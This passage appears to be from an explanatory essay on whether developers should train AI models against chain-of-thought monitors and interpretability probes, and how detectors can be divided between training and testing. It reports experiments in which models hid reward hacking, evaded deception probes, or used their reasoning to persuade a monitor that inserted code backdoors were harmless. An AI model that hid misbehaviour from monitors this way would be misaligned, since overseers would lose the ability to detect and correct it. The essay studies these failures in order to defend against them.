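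Yudkowsky describes two effects but doesn't say which is larger. Mowshowitz expects hiding to be the larger effect eventually, and cites OpenAI's experiment with penalised reasoning. In that experiment, a modest amount of training with the monitor in the reward produced a more capable model that cheated no more than the baseline, and hiding appeared later. Mowshowitz thinks a model first learns not to cheat because that is easier to learn than fooling the monitor, even though fooling the monitor earns more reward.

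The set-up may also have made exploits unusually easy to hide. The monitor read the model's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits, so the model could keep using an exploit as long as it stopped writing about it in its reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who argued that honest work might have been the easier option if the monitor had seen everything.

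### Every training signal is a proxy

Neel Nanda replied to the rule in February 2026, in an essay that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes at length. He argued that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and that outputs that look good to a judge are one such stand-in. He saw "no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals should be forbidden", and said that how dangerous each is to train on is an empirical question. Some things may also be easiest to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

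John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, also gives outputs no special status but draws the opposite conclusion. He objects to training on human ratings of outputs as well as on internals. He would rather write the right goal directly into a network, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Bronson Schoen, who had studied metagaming in o3, answered that outputs and internals do differ. Developers who train on outputs can still check the reasoning that led to them, and the activations behind that reasoning. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing deeper to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes stop working, non-linear ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The experiments with refitted probes support him so far, though they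 were short.

They also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen thinks companies should have to show that a method doesn't cause hiding before they adopt it, but he expects them to adopt any useful method until someone shows that it does. Nanda thinks such a demonstration would be easy to produce, and worries more about a taboo on promising research. Both could be right, since Nanda is defending research and Schoen is worried about released models. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both graded reasoning by accident, which suggests that companies can break even the rules they accept.

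### Dividing the detectors

The April post proposes using some detectors in training and keeping others for evaluation. How well this works depends on whether the detectors fail in the same cases. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of lies, and training against the first removes every lie it catches. The second still catches 90% of the remaining lies if the two detectors' misses are unrelated, but none of them if both detectors miss the same lies.

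Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought. But he insists that developers hold out at least one test and never train on "anything remotely similar to it". He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate for that test.

The post suggests that with enough variety, developers might even train against all of their detectors, and compares them to parents, who rarely withhold a lesson from a child to test whether the other lessons worked. But parents can keep watching the child for years, which serves as a held-out test. Developers who had trained against every detector would have no comparable way to tell good behaviour from well-hidden misbehaviour.

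### The cost of hiding

Whether training removes a behaviour or hides it probably depends on how easily the model can hide the relevant feature without impairing its other computation. Adding one vector to every activation defeats a frozen probe and barely affects the rest of the model's computation. A feature the model needs for its tasks is harder to disguise, because the rest of the network must still be able to read it.

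In an Anthropic experiment, researchers rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting backdoors into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its written reasoning to design subtler backdoors. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. Once the reward included both monitors, the model could no longer use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting one of them, because any planning that would have fooled the code-only monitor was visible to the one that saw the reasoning.

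*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from July 2026, applies similar reasoning to probes. It relies heavily on *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on coding tasks where hard-coding the test's answer earned the most reward, and penalised answers that a deception probe flagged. They used the probe only to score answers, but as in other work that did this, the penalty could still reinforce text that happened to evade the probe. Some models presented hard-coding as good engineering, some admitted to it after the graded code, and some filled the context with noise. When the probe penalty and KL penalty were large enough, all four models studied became honest and passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat.

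The most awkward result for Mowshowitz's rule is that training on the task reward alone, with no probe penalty, reduced the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models had apparently come to represent hard-coding as honest, and the share of responses that called it acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. Adding the probe penalty did not increase this drift. A new probe fitted to the same task still detected hard-coding perfectly. So training only on X does not keep T working, and developers need to recheck their probes even if they follow the rule.

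Gupta and Jenner found less reassuring results in *RL-Obfuscation*, where they rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe missed. About 30% of the evasion remained when they ran identical text through the original and trained models, so training had changed the activations for the same text. According to the review, the models learned to evade the probe because no honest answer could earn the reward in that experiment. That fits the argument about the easiest available solution, but it leaves open what happens on tasks where honest solutions exist but are very hard to find.

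The review also argues that probes are a better training signal than chain-of-thought monitors. Developers can fit many probes to different layers and datasets and keep some out of training. But if training moves a computation out of the written reasoning, no monitor of that reasoning will detect it.

### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) makes the most ambitious case for using internals. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants developers to see what each training example would teach a model and choose which parts the model learns. In its example, training on many maths solutions written in a pirate's voice makes a model better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activations into many features that researchers can label, and shows how strongly a solution pushes on each one. Developers could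 then let the model learn the maths without the pirate voice.

Simply deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, as Goodfire acknowledges. Suppose the correct output for an input of 2 is 6, and either of two weights, both starting at zero, could produce it. One is labelled "pirate speech" and the other has no label. If developers block the labelled weight, the error stays at 6 and training raises the unlabelled weight to 3. The model then talks like a pirate through a weight that isn't labelled for it. Goodfire's principle is therefore "not fighting backprop", which means not leaving an error that gradient descent can reduce by changing other weights. Preventative steering, which Goodfire lists among its inspirations, does this by supplying the output during training.

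In *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a discussion of the essay, one critic argued that developers could safely choose among parts of an update only if they could correctly interpret all of them. Because they can't, the critic said, the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. The two-weight example supports this criticism when fitting the data still requires the unwanted behaviour, but the criticism is weaker when the model can fit the data another way. Goodfire reports that some of its changes to gradients have held up in its experiments so far, but the essay doesn't describe them in enough detail for outsiders to judge.

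The best evidence for using a model's internals in training is the work on hallucinations by Prasad and colleagues, which used probes to provide rewards. Goodfire reports that these rewards kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

Goodfire also proposes its own way of dividing tools between training and a final test. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while the final test can use slow, compute-intensive ones, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. The company concedes that these tools may fail together if they all depend on the same assumption about how networks store information. It also says that any such solution is hypothetical until someone has tested it extensively.

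### Rewards that read beliefs without changing them

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that human brains do something similar and avoid some of the problems. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so some innate reward must respond to the contents of a belief.

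On his account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change when they predict the senses badly, and desires change in response to reward. He suggests treating desires as a linear score on beliefs. If $b$ is a list of numbers that represents the beliefs involved in a plan, $d$ the learned desires and $r(b)$ a reward that reads those beliefs, a simple version would be

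$$V = d\cdot b, \qquad \Delta d \propto \big(r(b) - V\big)\,b$$

where $V$ is how good the plan seems. Suppose a plan includes the belief "my friend will suffer" at strength 1, the reward is −1 and $d$ starts at 0. With a step size of 0.5, the desire moves to −0.5 and the plan becomes less attractive. The belief stays at 1, because the reward never updates it. In a language model, the same weights hold both, so an update driven by the reward can also change the beliefs that the tool reads.

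About a week after writing the essay, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, and plan A sets off the detector but plan B doesn't. The reward can't directly create B, but if the system tries B by chance, the reward will make B more common. The system might also reach B gradually through plans that partly resemble it. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the same approach in a language model, because the reward can't directly change the beliefs the system uses to build plans.

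He doesn't claim the human version is very robust. People can learn to direct their attention away from thoughts that would trigger an unpleasant social reaction, even while understanding the situation well. Gradient routing might separate beliefs from desires in a neural network, but it isn't clear that any set of weights holds only desires, or how developers could create one without making the model worse.

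### Using a detector only to accept or reject

Matt MacDermott avoids training on the detector. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), he imagines training methods that produce a misaligned model 90% of the time, and a detector that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If a small change to the weights lets a misaligned model pass, a penalty for failing will probably produce that change, and about 10% of the models that pass will be aligned. If developers instead train without the penalty, discard any model that fails and start again, 50% of the models that pass will be aligned.

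The calculation is Bayes' rule. Let $m$ be the share of candidates that are misaligned, $t$ the share of misaligned models that the test catches and $f$ the share of aligned models that it wrongly rejects. Then

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{m(1-t)}{m(1-t)+(1-m)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 20% of candidates are misaligned, and the test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the aligned ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are misaligned and 20 of those pass, while 760 of the 800 aligned ones pass. So 20 of the 780 that pass, or 2.6%, are misaligned.

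That figure depends on a catch rate measured on models not trained against the test. If training lowers the catch rate to 30%, 140 misaligned models pass and the share rises to 15.6%. If the catch rate falls to 5%, equal to the false alarm rate, the share is 20%, the same as with no test. Developers who still believed the old catch rate would report 2.6% in both cases.

Training on the test could still be worth it if it made enough models aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, states the condition in odds:

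$$\text{odds after passing} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\text{odds before}$$

In the example, the odds of alignment are 4 to 1 before the test. Passing multiplies them by 9.5, to 38 to 1, so about 2.6% of the models that pass are misaligned. Training that makes the test useless would have to reduce misalignment from 20% to below 2.6% to do better than using the test to screen models. If the test caught only half of misaligned models, 11.6% of those that passed would be misaligned. Training that cut misalignment to 10% would then be an improvement, but developers would need a different test to confirm the reduction.

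Rejecting models is also expensive. In MacDermott's scenario only 18% of models pass, so developers would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that does. In the reply's example, each run costs $10 billion, and a company that can afford only one or two may care more about improving its first attempt.

### When rejection becomes selection

MacDermott's calculation assumes that each new model is an independent draw. In practice, one company's attempts share people, data and ideas. Suppose the company has a single training method, with an 80% chance that it always produces aligned models and a 20% chance that it never does. If the first model passes the same test, the chance that it is misaligned is again 2.6%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance that the second is misaligned is 32%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the chance that the third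 is misaligned is about 90%. With independent draws, the chance would stay at 2.6% for a model that passes, however many had failed before it.

Building new models from those that pass a test also selects for models that evade it, even if the test never supplies a gradient. Suppose each generation of training makes 20% of the aligned models misaligned, and that once a misaligned model evades the test, it and its successors always evade it. The test catches 90% of misaligned models in the first generation but only 49% in the fifth, because the ones that evade it accumulate.

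Mowshowitz warns that if developers use a monitor to find exploits and then fix only those, they may indirectly steer the model towards exploits the monitor can't detect. OpenAI had already raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. As a precaution, the alignment researcher Beren Millidge has suggested giving models more scrutiny the more rounds of adjustment they have gone through, and keeping some tools whose alarm ends the whole process.

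A good held-out test also can't make up for a very poor training method. In MacDermott's example, 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so only 2% of the models that pass are aligned. Requiring models to pass five such tests with unrelated errors would raise this to 24%.

### What would change the argument

Spoiling an internal test does more harm when developers rely on it more. Nanda wrote that researchers hadn't yet shown internals to be useful for anything important except probes for misuse. That claim is harder to defend now. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested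 but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking as it happens.

The chain of thought, Kokotajlo's preferred held-out test, is becoming less informative. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This weakens the July review's case for using probes in training rather than keeping them for testing, since developers may soon need them for the checks that written reasoning now provides.

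Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that researchers who can detect misalignment can study how to remove it by iterating or even training against their detectors, and that this is more useful when the detectors are more robust. Such experiments could address much of the dispute without involving a released model. Researchers could give models known kinds of misbehaviour, train them against one detector for a long time, and then measure how much misbehaviour remains and how well the other detectors find it.

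Defenders of the rule should soften it if the misbehaviour nearly disappears and the other detectors still find what is left, including on tasks where honest work is difficult. Supporters of conditional use should back away from it if the misbehaviour persists and detectors that seemed unrelated fail along with the one used in training. To change his mind, Nanda would want evidence that the method fails at its purpose or breaks a tool developers really need, not just evidence of some hiding.
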